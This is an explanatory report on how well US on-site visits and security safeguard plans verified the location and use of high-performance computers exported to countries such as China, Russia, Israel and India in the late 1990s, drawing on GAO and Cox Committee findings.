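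The Commerce Department had publicly identified Ben-Gurion University in Israel as an entity of proliferation concern before June 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. In its 1999 review, GAO looked at nine proposed exports that agencies had objected to, all to buyers that had earlier received high-performance computers without a license. Commerce licensed one and returned the other eight applications without action, which in effect stopped those exports. One of the nine was to an Israeli university, not named by GAO, that might have had connections to proliferation work. Four others were to telecommunications companies and universities in China, and the agencies feared diversion to military or proliferation-related activities. Commerce pointed out that the nine were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed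 exports. GAO agreed that this was a small proportion but thought the cases showed that the advance notices were catching suspect buyers.

Telecommunications users accounted for 29 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's 39 objections to exports to China. The agency saw ties between these users and the Chinese military, so the computers could help the military with command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and send orders. The Cox Committee reported that leading Chinese strategists were publicly urging the army to build better automated networks for this purpose.

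In such a case there may be no hidden job. A computer that manages a telephone network does the same work for civilian and military callers. An inspector would find a telephone company running telephone software, as declared, and even a complete and accurate usage log would not weaken the agency's objection. The objection depends on whose calls the network carries, which the agency had to judge from what it knew about the company. It made sense to object before the export, since a visit afterwards would have added almost nothing.

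### American laboratories and their own foreign users

The Cox Committee found that the US weapons laboratories could not tell what their own computers had been running, or for whom. Under a US rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The committee held that this rule generally covered Chinese nationals who used the laboratories' high-performance computers, including over the Internet. The laboratories therefore had to know what these users were doing, much as the Commerce Department had to know what buyers abroad were doing.

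According to the committee, the laboratories had no effective system for auditing the codes that Chinese users ran, so they could not verify that they were obeying the law or that Chinese military or intelligence organisations were not using the computers to design weapons. The laboratories did not even rate their HPCs in MTOPS. The committee found that foreign nationals were using a laboratory computer that was modest by Energy Department standards but well above the control threshold, yet Commerce officials could not remember ever receiving a deemed-export application from a laboratory. Hundreds of students and staff at five universities also had access to the weapons laboratories' computers through a research program, and as many as half of them were foreign nationals.

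Unlike a visiting inspector, these laboratories owned the computers, issued the accounts, kept the logs and employed people who could recognise a weapons program. They didn't have to negotiate with a foreign government or give notice of a visit. If they did not know what their users were running, two export enforcement agents spending an afternoon at a site in Russia had little chance of finding out what had been run there.

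The committee criticized the laboratories for not building an audit system, but it did not show that building one was impossible. An owner can require users to submit their source code, or let outsiders run only approved programs. But David Nokes, the network administrator at Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, said that every operating system has vulnerabilities that a knowledgeable user with a valid account can exploit. A skilled user might therefore evade even an honest owner's records. In November 1998, the Secretary of Energy issued an action plan that included a task force on foreign nationals' use of the laboratories' HPCs and gave it six months to report.

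## How long did a visit's findings stay true?

An inspector recorded the state of a computer on one day. The serial number would still identify the unit later, but the rest of an accurate record could become wrong. The owner could move or sell the machine, and someone could add processors. Even if the hardware stayed the same, the owner could take on different work or users. Commerce would still have a favorable result on file after any of these changes.

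### Moving or selling the machine

These computers were not hard to move. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that, after two years of negotiation with the United States, Russia agreed to transfer 16 IBM computers from its nuclear weapons site at Sarov to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. Russia could have moved them back just as easily.

An owner who wanted to sell could find buyers easily. The Commerce Department's announcement of the 1998 Stanford study described a flourishing world market where mail-order firms and distributors sold new and used systems (copied to an internet mailing list by Young 1998, *HPC Report*). Manufacturers did not always know where the used ones went. The 1995 Stanford study argued that newer models replace an HPC about two years after its launch, and that the vendor may then lose track of the old machines. GAO criticized the study's broader conclusions,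 but this point is plausible because a vendor's engineers see a machine while its owner pays for support, and a second owner may not pay for it.

Commerce tried to prevent unapproved sales through license conditions. According to the Cox Committee, one condition barred re-export of the computer, or its transfer within the country, without the bureau's prior written approval. GAO found a similar ban in all 16 licenses that Commerce approved after agencies had objected to an advance notice. Between February 1998 and March 1999, however, the agencies let 828 proposed exports go ahead without a license. Over roughly the same period, Commerce also approved 53 license applications that exporters had submitted directly. Even if all 53 of those licenses included the ban, it covered only 69 of 897 exports, or about 8 percent. The export regulations also restricted re-exports and some domestic transfers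 of machines exported without a license, but their buyers had no specific license condition to accept.

A ban on unapproved resale lets the government punish violators, and a law-abiding owner would ask permission first, but Commerce would still have to find out about an unapproved sale. Inspectors asked whether anyone had resold the machine, but this could reveal only sales made before their visit.

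### Adding processors

A November 1998 Defense Department study, which the Cox Committee summarised, warned that a buyer could declare a system at or below the 7,000 MTOPS threshold, then upgrade it with processors that each rated below 2,000 MTOPS, without anyone having to notify Commerce of the additions.

Under the performance formula, when processors rated at 1,500 MTOPS share memory, a buyer could gain 1,125 MTOPS from each one after the first, or 75 percent of its own rating.

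| Processors of 1,500 MTOPS | Machine's rating (MTOPS) | Rules for a civilian buyer in Tier 3, late 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | No notice, no visit |
| 2 | 2,625 | Notice and visit |
| 5 | 6,000 | Notice and visit |
| 6 | 7,125 | License and visit |
| 9 | 10,500 | License and visit, possibly with safeguards at the site |

A buyer could declare the five-processor machine, wait for the inspectors to count five processors, and then install four more. The favorable result would have been correct on the day of the visit. A buyer who started with one processor would have avoided the visit.

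It's not clear that the Defense Department was right about the notice. The February 1998 rule covered parts that the exporter knew would push an existing machine past 2,000 MTOPS. The study may rest on a reading that the rule did not apply to a machine already above that level. In any case, the rule depended on the exporter's knowledge, which the regulations defined broadly to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. But a dealer who received an ordinary order for four processors would have no sign of an upgrade to ignore, and the buyer did not have to use the dealer who sold the original machine. By May 2000, GAO told the Senate, companies could ship processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian users in many Tier 3 countries, including China and Russia. The other key parts of four- and eight-processor computers were generally free of controls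 too.

A buyer could have done all this, but when GAO asked government agencies about violations in 1998, they provided no evidence that any country of concern had increased the power of an American machine in breach of the rules.

This lack of evidence offers little reassurance, because hardly anyone had checked. The agencies gave that answer before the first year of mandatory visits had ended, and China had not let American inspectors in until that June.

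Adding processors also had practical limits. According to the Cox Committee's summary of an August 1995 Defense Department memorandum, the department's laboratories were not running shared-memory machines effectively with more than 12 processors. Going from five processors to nine was therefore realistic, but much of the speed added by going to forty might have gone unused.

Such an upgrade soon mattered less legally. In July 1999, eight months after the warning, the license level for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose to 12,300 MTOPS, so a nine-processor machine of this type no longer needed a license, though it was as useful for weapons work as before.

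### Licensing each machine at its largest size

In a 1998 Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They also discussed a remedy for hidden upgrades, which according to GAO was to assess each computer at its highest attainable performance instead of its configuration when exported. A cabinet with room for nine 1,500-MTOPS processors would count as a 10,500-MTOPS computer even if the buyer ordered it with one.

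This would have let the inspector skip the processor count and check only the model and serial number, because upgrades within the cabinet's capacity would no longer have mattered.

The proposal would have burdened exporters, as well as buyers who never meant to expand their machines. In 1998 a civilian buyer could get the five-processor machine without a license, but under the proposal would have needed one. The 1995 Defense memorandum had also argued against setting control levels by the maximum number of processors that a massively parallel machine (one with a very large number of processors) could hold, partly because not all of such a machine's theoretical speed was usable.

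The rating would also have become wrong eventually. Owners can replace processors as well as add them, and nine processors of 3,000 MTOPS in the same cabinet would rate 21,000. To account for this, reviewers would have had to guess which processors manufacturers would sell a few years later.

GAO did not evaluate the study's analysis, but in September 1998 it recommended that Commerce and other agencies examine the proposal. It also suggested that they consider physically modifying machines bound for Tier 3 so that nobody could upgrade them past the allowed level. GAO's record now misleadingly marks the recommendation "Closed – Implemented". According to the note beside it, Commerce and Defense studied a few alternatives to the performance measure, but examined neither of GAO's suggestions and planned no further action.

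### Linking computers into a cluster

An owner could also gain computing power without opening the cabinet, by clustering, which means connecting many personal computers or workstations so that they work together on the same task. The rating formula does not add together machines joined only by a local area network, so each computer in such a cluster keeps its own rating. An inspector could find the right unit at the right address with the right processors and record nothing about the computers it worked with. Commerce's guidelines covered people with remote access but not neighbouring machines.

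According to the Cox Committee, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, predicted that by 1996 users could connect computers totalling 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS and, on a suitable problem, get about the performance of a single 20,000-MTOPS machine. The cluster would therefore deliver a quarter to a half of its nominal speed. This would take six months to a year of effort, and the cluster would be awkward to use.

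Twenty-two computers of 1,900 MTOPS each would total 41,800 MTOPS, enough to reach the bottom of that range. None of the 22 was fast enough to require a visit. Customers in China bought about 4.5 million personal computers and workstations in 1998, so checking machines of that kind was not feasible.

The estimate was weakly supported, because it came from a series of meetings of specialists and the institute kept none of the documentation. The committee also noted that nobody had yet shown how much time and money it would take to run important defense programs on linked systems. In May 2000 GAO was more confident about the hardware, telling the Senate that an organisation could build a very powerful system from components that needed no export license, with operating software from the internet.

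McLoughlin and Fergusson list clustering by Chinese users among the Cox Committee's findings, and report that the committee wanted a law requiring tests, before export, of computers that buyers might combine this way. Testing before the sale makes more sense than looking for clusters during visits, since an owner can disconnect the cables while inspectors are there. But a test would show only that a computer could join a cluster, which was true of many ordinary computers.

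### A change of user

A civilian institute can accept a weapons contract or open accounts for outsiders a month after the inspectors leave, without any change to the hardware.

A buyer can also become unacceptable because the US government changes its policy. GAO examined nine objections to exporting to buyers who had earlier obtained HPCs without a license. Four concerned India, and the agencies based them on the sanctions that President Clinton imposed in June 1998, after India's nuclear tests. The buyers may have done nothing new. The agencies' objections could stop further exports to them, but the earlier computers were already installed.

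The agencies reconsidered these users only because they tried to buy again. If an organisation bought only one computer, no new notice would prompt anyone to look again. The first review might also have been shallow. The Defense study of November 1998 described the working assumption that a buyer was legitimate if the department had no information about it. The study said this was probably true in most cases but found no way to verify that the computers were not reaching users of concern.

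### Whether inspectors went back

The law required one verification of each computer. GAO's review mentions no deadline for it and no requirement for a second. Repeat visits would have been hard to fit in, since 286 of the 390 computers exported in the first year were still waiting for their first. The Clinton administration also opposed routine return visits. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, it argued that visiting every site, regardless of the user's business or the number of previous visits, would be ineffective and wasteful.

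That argument is reasonable for a bank that has passed three checks. But the law based visits on the number of machines bought, not the time since the last visit. An organisation that bought a new HPC every year would be due a visit every year, while one that bought a single machine could expect only one, even though frequent buyers were not necessarily riskier.

Visiting only once also weakened deterrence. Because the law set no deadline, an owner who had not yet been inspected might expect a visit at any time, but afterward could be fairly sure that nobody would return. In China, even an owner who had never been inspected could be sure that nobody would come once a computer had been in the country for six months, because the government allowed no visits after that.

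Nobody measured how often computers moved or changed hands, so this example uses an invented rate to show what return visits could have added. Suppose one machine in ten leaves its declared site each year without notice. If inspectors confirm every location on delivery and never return, their findings will still be correct for 90 percent of the machines after one year, 73 percent after three and 59 percent after five. If they visit the machines still in place every year, no more than about 10 percent of their current findings will be wrong at any time.

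If exports had continued at 390 a year, visiting each machine annually for three years would have required Commerce to make 1,170 visits a year. It completed only 104 of the first year's checks.

### Could Commerce keep checking every machine?

Commerce thought it would soon be unable to visit every machine even once. In its comments on the 1999 review, it told GAO that computers were becoming faster and cheaper, and that the mandatory checks already took enforcement staff away from investigations. GAO replied that Commerce had provided no analysis showing at what point it could no longer do all the checks. Commerce also could not name any other post-shipment check it had dropped for lack of resources.

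GAO was right that Commerce had not made its case, but the trend was real. By 2001, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. If the verification level had stayed at 2,000, officials would have had to visit ordinary office computers all over Tier 3. Congress largely avoided this in October 1999 by letting the verification level rise with the advance-notice level, which reached 6,500 MTOPS early in 2000 and 12,500 that August.

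The backlog grew anyway, and in January 2002 Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. He also said the Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses, so the delay was not due only to machines getting cheaper and faster.

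## What did the visits of the 1990s find, and what did they miss?

In the first year of mandatory visits, American companies exported 390 high-performance computers to Tier 3 countries. US officials completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent, and rated every one favorable. GAO published the figures by country:

| Country | Exported | Checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
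| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Twelve other countries | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, officials checked 103 of 199 computers. Of the other 96, embassies and consulates had pending requests to check 32, and Commerce planned to check 55 in the coming year. The remaining nine included two cancelled exports, two computers on ships, and two that a distributor had sold to a military user.

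### Why officials checked only one computer in China

China bought almost half of the computers. It refused visits to the 105 that arrived before its June 1998 arrangement with Commerce, saying that such visits infringed its sovereignty. Another 82 arrived after the arrangement but could not be visited because they lacked the necessary Chinese end-user certificate. The exporters had broken no rule, because the United States did not require the certificate for these computers until February 1999. Requests to visit the last three were pending.

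The arrangement also limited what a completed visit could prove, though accounts of its terms differ. The Clinton administration did not let the Cox Committee publish the terms in full because China would have objected. According to the committee, China treated American requests as non-binding, decided whether and when a visit took place, and insisted that one of its own ministries conduct it. American embassy staff could attend only if China invited them, and nobody could visit a computer that had been in the country for more than six months.

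Iain Baird, a senior official at the Bureau of Export Administration, described somewhat better terms, under which China's Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation conducted the checks with the US commercial attaché present. GAO's 1999 review went further and described the United States as conducting the checks, under certain conditions. The arrangement was not legally binding, so its wording mattered less than how it worked in practice, and there was only one completed visit to judge that by.

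An attaché who attended a visit could read a serial number as well as any other official, so the committee went a little too far in calling the agreement useless. But if a Chinese ministry was in charge, the attaché probably had little say over which rooms to enter or which staff to question, and no chance of arriving unannounced.

China's right to refuse was a bigger problem. Suppose 10 of 100 computers belong to buyers with something to hide, and Beijing refuses visits to those ten. Officials visit the other 90 and get 90 favorable results, whatever is happening at the ten. They would learn more from the refusals than from the visits. But in the first year, the shipping date and the missing certificates explained nearly all the missed visits, so officials could not tell from a missed visit which buyers to worry about.

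### How the known diversions came to light

Four diversions of American computers from this period are fairly well documented. Officials discovered only one of them by checking on the machines.

That case was a distributor's sale to a military user. GAO did not name the country or the companies, but the country was probably Egypt. In a later charging letter, the Commerce Department accused Sun Microsystems of exporting two servers, rated at 2,475 MTOPS, in March 1998 and transferring them through its Egyptian distributor to a military user. In GAO's list of unfinished checks, the miscellaneous group that contains this case includes two computers in Egypt and two in the United Arab Emirates, so the match is not certain.

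The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003) names the user as the Egyptian Army and says that Sun knew this. It dates the export to December 1997, three months earlier than the charging letter does. The date matters for judging the other safeguards because the advance-notice rule took effect on February 3, 1998. If the export took place in March, the reviewing agencies should have had a chance to object, and the sale either passed their review or avoided it, whereas in December there was no notice to review. On either date, if this is GAO's case, a government check uncovered what Sun already knew and had not reported, which is the best evidence that the visits were worth making.

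The diversion to Changsha, in China's Hunan province, was discovered through questions about the buyer. In February 1997, Sun exported a server of about 2,700 MTOPS, and its freight agent declared the Hong Kong warehouse of a reseller, Automated Systems, as the final recipient. The reseller forwarded the server to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in March. Anyone using these export declarations to list computers to visit in China would have left this one out.

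According to the Cox Committee, Frank Deliberti, a Commerce enforcement official, learned of the sale and asked the US embassy in Beijing about the institute. He passed on what he found to Sun, which began trying to get its computer back. The computer was back in the United States by November 6, 1997. The buyer's identity was enough to show that something was wrong, so no one had to inspect the machine.

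An embassy officer had also asked the Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation about the institute. The ministry first denied that the institute had any link to the military. Later it said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, which reportedly belonged to China's defense science and industry commission. Both answers conflict with the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2003 announcement, which treats the institute as a real military user with courses specialising in missile and rocket technology. The June after giving these answers, the ministry took charge of visits to American computers in China.

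The paperwork in this case was also unreliable. Commerce subpoenaed Sun in July 1997. It later charged that a Sun employee had then changed the end use on a compliance letter from "Education Only" to "Electricity City" before the company handed it over. An inspector using this letter would have checked the site against an invented purpose. Sun and two subsidiaries paid $291,000 to settle the Chinese and Egyptian charges, along with others about license conditions.

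The United States learned about the computers at Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories from Viktor Mikhailov, the country's minister of atomic energy, who told a press conference on January 13, 1997 that Russia had acquired American supercomputers. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond 1997) reports that the publicity was deliberate and that the ministry wanted the machines to simulate nuclear explosions. The ministry claimed to have four servers from Silicon Graphics and one IBM system. The Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers* describes the US government as shocked.

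The Silicon Graphics machines had gone to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two best-known warhead design laboratories. In a statement the next month, Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had shipped them on the understanding that they were for environmental research. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that the company also said it had not known Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. But a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters listed nuclear weapons development as the site's product line and listed no civilian products. An inspector would have seen the problem on arrival, but a salesperson would also have found it by looking up the customer.

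Even so, the visits that Congress later required might not have covered these four servers, although their sale was one of those that prompted the law. The 1997 law required visits only for computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS. By the Russian account, the four servers had a combined rating of more than 4,400, or about 1,100 each if they were alike. Silicon Graphics shipped upgrades in January 1997 that may have raised those ratings, possibly above the threshold.

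The IBM case took longer to emerge. Mikhailov had mentioned a single IBM system. Later in 1997, the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers* relayed a *New York Times* report that Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory at Sarov, had obtained 16. IBM's Moscow subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to selling the laboratory 17 computers without licenses. American investigators had been working since early 1997 and may have uncovered some of these later details, but they were following up Russia's own disclosure.

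Part of the confusion may have been about what counted as one computer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers* describes the Arzamas-16 machine as a single IBM with 16 processors and mentions a second IBM. The total would be 17 if the prosecutors counted each processor as a computer. An inspector would have needed to settle this first, because the performance rating depended on it.

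IBM was in a position to know where the computers were. Miller (1998), reporting the guilty plea for the *Washington Post*, wrote that the Moscow subsidiary had told headquarters they were for oil field research. A Russian employee of IBM then installed at least 16 of them at the weapons laboratory. Officials in Washington knew of Russian demand for such machines, but not that someone had met it. The White House was turning down requests from IBM and Hewlett-Packard at almost the same time as the Silicon Graphics machines were arriving, and Diamond describes Russian attempts to buy similar computers directly.

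Knowing where the computers were did not establish how they were used. In March 1998, a State Department spokesman was asked about a *Washington Times* story that Russia was obstructing the investigation into whether American computers were part of its nuclear program. He said he believed the story was generally accurate (U.S. Department of State, *Daily Press Briefing*, 1998).

The Cox Committee also lists four companies that the United States punished between December 1996 and June 1997 for sending computer equipment to China in earlier years, in one case to a nuclear equipment factory. On-site visits cannot have exposed these sales, because no such visits had yet taken place in China.

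In all four main cases, the computers were with a user who should not have had them without a license. An inspector who reached the right building could have seen this without any computer expertise. None of the cases involved a computer that was in the right place, with a genuine civilian user, but secretly doing weapons work. Such cases may have been rare, but they would also have been much harder to discover, since no minister was likely to announce one and no address would have looked suspicious. The known cases are therefore poor evidence of how common hidden misuse was.

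### What 104 favorable results can show

Suppose that the 104 computers had been a random sample of all those exported and a visit always revealed a missing machine. If a share p of the exported computers had gone missing, the chance of 104 clean results would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁴, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 2.8 percent. Clean results from all 104 visits would then be good evidence that fewer than about 3 percent of the exported computers had gone missing. If the two diverted computers count as visited, the limit rises to about 6 percent.

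If a visit reveals hidden misuse only with probability d, the chance of 104 clean results becomes (1 − dp)¹⁰⁴, and the limit on p becomes 2.8 percent divided by d. The detection rates in this table are only examples:

| Chance that a visit reveals the problem | Share of computers that could have it, given 104 clean results (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 5% | 57% |
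| Under 2.8% | No limit |

The top row is roughly right for a missing computer, but one of the lower rows is more plausible for undeclared weapons work at a civilian site. If a tenth of the computers were used for such work and a visit revealed it one time in ten, Commerce would have had about a 35 percent chance of finding none.

The sample was also far from random. Of the 104 checks, 83 were in Israel, Russia or India, and one was in China. If the unchecked computers outside China were like the checked ones, one would expect only about two more diversions among them. No such estimate is possible for the 190 unchecked computers in China, which were nearly half of all the exports.

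The clean record could mean that the visits deterred misuse or that they failed to notice it. Buyers may have behaved well partly because they expected inspectors. But Sun's Egyptian sale took place after the law had passed, and buyers in China had little reason to expect a visit.

### GAO's wider review in 2004

In January 2004, GAO reported on post-shipment checks of all dual-use goods, which have both commercial and military uses. Its staff analysed export licenses from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and read the reports on 428 checks in eight countries of concern, including China, India, Israel and Russia. They surveyed 35 agents who had travelled to do such checks, and 26 replied. They also watched a team at work in Russia and spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

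Commerce had approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern in those three years, so the 428 checks covered about 6 percent. It had chosen the checks largely by the sensitivity of the goods. Officials rated 82 percent of the checks favorable. Unlike the perfect record of 1998, this was a percentage of all the checks GAO reviewed, including inconclusive ones and those in which agents could not account for the whole shipment.

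GAO found that some of the favorable ratings were based on little evidence. In 62 cases, more than one in six of the favorable results, no agent had seen the item. In 104 cases, officials had visited the importer instead of the company using the goods, and they rated 57 of these favorable. One Russian company had imported thermal imaging cameras for demonstrations, and all but one of the cameras were elsewhere when the agents visited. The agents took the company's word for how it was using the cameras and rated the check favorable.

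The checks were weaker still on license conditions, such as bans on military use or on network connections. Nearly every license for these countries had conditions, but 9 of the 25 companies said officials had neither asked about compliance nor tried to verify it. Only five companies had a copy of the license with its conditions. When GAO asked one Indian company for the license conditions, the company produced the sales contract instead.

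Over three-quarters of the agents who replied had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields, which together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. Still, about two-thirds said it was easy to assess compliance with the conditions on digital computers. The Energy Department's laboratory officials had been much less optimistic. The agents may have been thinking of conditions they could check by looking, such as where the computer was. Their answers reflected their confidence, and GAO did not test whether their judgments were correct.

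An unfavorable result had limited consequences. Worldwide, 81 unfavorable checks put 53 companies on an internal watch list, but these companies could still receive licenses. Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check, although their database did not record where cases came from. Sun settled the Egyptian charges in December 2003, two months after GAO finished its fieldwork. If the Egyptian sale was the distributor case, Commerce then had at least one closed case in which a check had played a part.

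GAO concluded that the checks gave only limited assurance that buyers were using the goods properly. Julie Myers, Commerce's assistant secretary for export enforcement, replied that GAO had expected too much of the checks, which were valid for an item's location and use "at one point in time". She also said GAO had undervalued their help with later licensing decisions. For example, Commerce had recently refused a license because a check had found the buyer diverting crime-control equipment to China. But Myers accepted that officials should not have given favorable ratings to the checks that GAO criticized, and said that new procedures, in place since June 2003, would put such checks in another category.

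A GAO example suggests that better preparation could make a visit more useful. In February 2003, engineers from the Defense and Commerce Departments spent a day learning about the semiconductor manufacturing tools covered by a license. They then examined the equipment in China and found the company had complied with the license conditions. Such conditions can limit the size of the features on the chips the tools make, which gives an engineer something physical to examine.

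## Did stricter safeguards do better at verifying use?

Stricter safeguards could, in principle, verify use better than a visit alone. When a computer needed an export license, the US government could require the buyer to sign a Security Safeguard Plan, a list of protective and monitoring duties. While a visit gave officials one look at a machine, a plan required people at the site to watch it continuously and keep records that an inspector could read months later. But by 1998 US officials no longer read those records, and most exported computers had no plan.

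### What the buyer agreed to

The Bureau of Export Administration listed possible safeguards in its January 1996 rule. The Cox Committee put the number at up to 36, and the bureau told each exporter which ones its license required. The buyer signed the safeguards plan, and the export-control authority of the buyer's country certified it and promised to tell the U.S. government of anything that might undermine the safeguards, such as a change of ownership. Banks, insurers, reservation systems and similar businesses usually got a reduced set.

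The bureau's successor later wrote a shorter standard plan for Tier 3 countries, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. Most commercial buyers could certify it themselves. About 90 percent of licenses for Tier 3 countries included the standard plan, according to that agency's guidance to exporters.

The main duties are listed below, with the claims about the computer that each one supports. All are in the standard plan except the outside audit, which was only on the 1996 list.

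| Duty | What it helps to establish | Who carries it out | Whom officials have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer without US approval | Location | End user | End user, between visits |
| No upgrade or linking to other machines to raise the rating without US approval | Configuration | End user | End user, between visits |
| Round-the-clock security monitoring | Location, users | Security staff at the site | Those staff |
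| Approving users and controlling passwords | Users | Security staff | Those staff, and everyone who holds a password |
| Inspecting programs and removing those outside the license | Purpose | Security staff | Their honesty and their ability to recognise a weapons program |
| Keeping and inspecting usage logs | Users, purpose | Security staff | Whoever controls the logging software |
| Quarterly outside audit | Users, purpose | Consultant approved by both governments | The consultant, who works at the end user's expense |
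| Short-notice inspection | All four claims | US officials | Whoever kept the stored records |

Security staff, whom the end user had to station at the site, did nearly all of the daily work. They could be effective against an outsider who broke in or a researcher who ran a private job at night. They were a poor defense against misuse by the institution itself, the kind seen in the known diversions of the 1990s, because a director who wanted weapons work done also employed them.

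The ban on certain nationalities had the same weakness. Under the standard plan, nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computer without US permission. Staff could enforce this by checking passports, but a Chinese or Russian weapons program would mostly employ Chinese or Russian citizens, whom the ban did not cover.

### Certifying programs before they ran

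The strictest conditions on the 1996 list addressed the problem of a weapons program stored under a harmless name. They divided all work on the computer into two modes. In development mode, users could write and change programs but could use only part of the machine's resources. In production mode, they could use all of its resources but could run only programs that the security staff and the exporter's representatives had certified as fitting the license. Nobody could change a certified program without further approval.

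Only the exporter's representatives could see or change the operating system's source code. This mattered because the operating system enforced the two modes and kept the logs. The security staff could also stop a job while it was running and inspect its output.

With certification, a renamed weapons program would have had to get past someone whose job was to check it, a much better test than a glance at the screen. That person might still not have recognised it, because a computer company's staff would know the operating system well but might never have seen a program for designing warheads. Certification would also have done little where the same program had civilian and military uses and only the input data differed. For those cases, the list also required the staff to take random samples of users' data.

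Universities needed an additional safeguard because many departments shared one machine. The 1996 list provided for a peer review group with an expert from each department or field authorized to use the computer. The group would review every request for computing time, set expected limits for each project, and report each month on any job that exceeded them. Experts in the right field are most likely to notice a strange calculation, but they would be judging their own colleagues. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a Cray supercomputer bound for a network connecting Israel's leading universities, and claims that several of them were known to be working on nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. A review group there would have drawn its members from the same universities.

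The standard plan kept the duties to inspect programs, though only "as necessary", and to remove any that did not fit the license. It omitted the two modes, the certification, and the peer review group.

### What an expert could infer from the logs

The 1996 list called for two kinds of log. The usage log had to show at least who used the computer, on what dates and at what times, and how much of the system's time they took. The authorization log had to show each user's name, project and the project's purpose. For each job in the usage log, an inspector could look up the user in the authorization log to see what that user was supposed to be doing. Any user missing from the authorization log would need an explanation.

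The bureau could also set a monthly quota of processor time, which the user could not exceed without the bureau's written approval. Suppose a weather office has a 5,000-MTOPS computer and needs it for six hours a day, or 180 hours in a 30-day month. The other 540 hours would give a hidden weapons project as many theoretical operations as a 3,750-MTOPS machine running continuously. A quota of 200 hours would leave only 20 hours, the equivalent of about 139 MTOPS, which is below the 200 MTOPS at which the Cox Committee's figures for nuclear weapons work begin.

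The comparison is rough, because a patient designer can accept longer waits. The quota would also have been hard to set this tightly, because a weather office could reasonably have asked for 600 hours to run a finer model.

A further condition required the operating system to record the characteristics of each production job, so that an expert could build a statistical profile of it. The rule did not specify which characteristics, but running time, memory use and the volume of data read and written would be obvious choices. A forecast for the same region on the same grid should have much the same profile every morning. If a job with the forecast's name took ten times as long as usual, that would be worth investigating, although the cause could be innocent, such as a finer grid.

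Profiles make it harder to hide one job under another's name, since the hidden job must also use similar computing resources. They would not expose a weapons program that had kept the same steady profile since the first day, because the inspector would see no change. To detect it, the inspector would need a profile of a real forecasting program from another site for comparison.

None of this works if the user can edit the logs. The 1996 conditions were meant to prevent that by denying the user the operating system's source code and by having the exporter's representatives present when staff generated the daily logs. The standard plan asks for software that maintains the integrity of the accounting and audit system, but the end user runs it. The later plan was stricter on storage, since staff had to keep the logs for at least two years instead of one, but looser on inspection, since staff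 had to inspect them "to the extent necessary" instead of daily.

In the 1996 rule, the bureau also estimated that each log would take about five minutes and each monthly report half an hour. A daily usage log would take about 30 hours a year. Five minutes seems reasonable for filing a record, but it is too short for anyone to judge a day's programs.

### Samples that an inspector could read later

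Random sampling could have solved the timing problem that made a single visit nearly useless. The 1996 conditions let an inspector examine source code, translated programs, and input and output data that staff had sampled earlier and stored securely. An inspector who came once a year could therefore see what the computer had been doing on many other days.

If barred jobs take up 5 percent of running time at random moments, one stored sample a week gives a 93 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of catching at least one such job in a year, provided the inspector recognises it. If the inspector recognises only half of such jobs, the chance is 73 percent. If a design team instead uses its 5 percent in a single stretch of 18 days, and the barred job fills the machine throughout, at least one weekly sample must include it, because any stretch that long contains a complete calendar week.

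However, the user's own security staff took the samples. The 1996 conditions could require the exporter's representatives to be present, which would have made it harder to replace an awkward sample. But if the staff warned the users beforehand, these percentages would be meaningless. The standard plan does not require sampling, though it does require staff to protect any archived user files and backups.

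### Auditors, supplier staff and remote monitoring

The authors of the 1996 list evidently saw the weakness of letting users monitor themselves, because several conditions brought in outsiders.

One was the quarterly audit, in which the consultant would check the computer's usage and the end user's compliance with the safeguards. As in financial auditing, an auditor paid by the client has some reason to be lenient, but here the exporting government could refuse to approve a particular consultant. Four audits a year by someone with access to the logs would have produced far more evidence about use than the single visit that the 1997 law required.

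Another condition required the exporter's representatives to be on site or readily available. In the strictest version, they supervised new accounts and passwords, did all the maintenance and controlled the spare parts. Because they did all the maintenance, they knew the machine's configuration better than any visiting inspector could and would notice extra processors.

Remote monitoring came closest to a continuous view. When the exporting government required it, the company could use an electronic connection to inspect work in progress, audit completed work, and collect logs and job profiles. Users would not know when the company was watching. Records copied abroad immediately would be safe from later deletion, and a break in the connection would raise questions. But the rule gave only the company's staff access to the connection, so the government would have had to rely on what the company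 told it.

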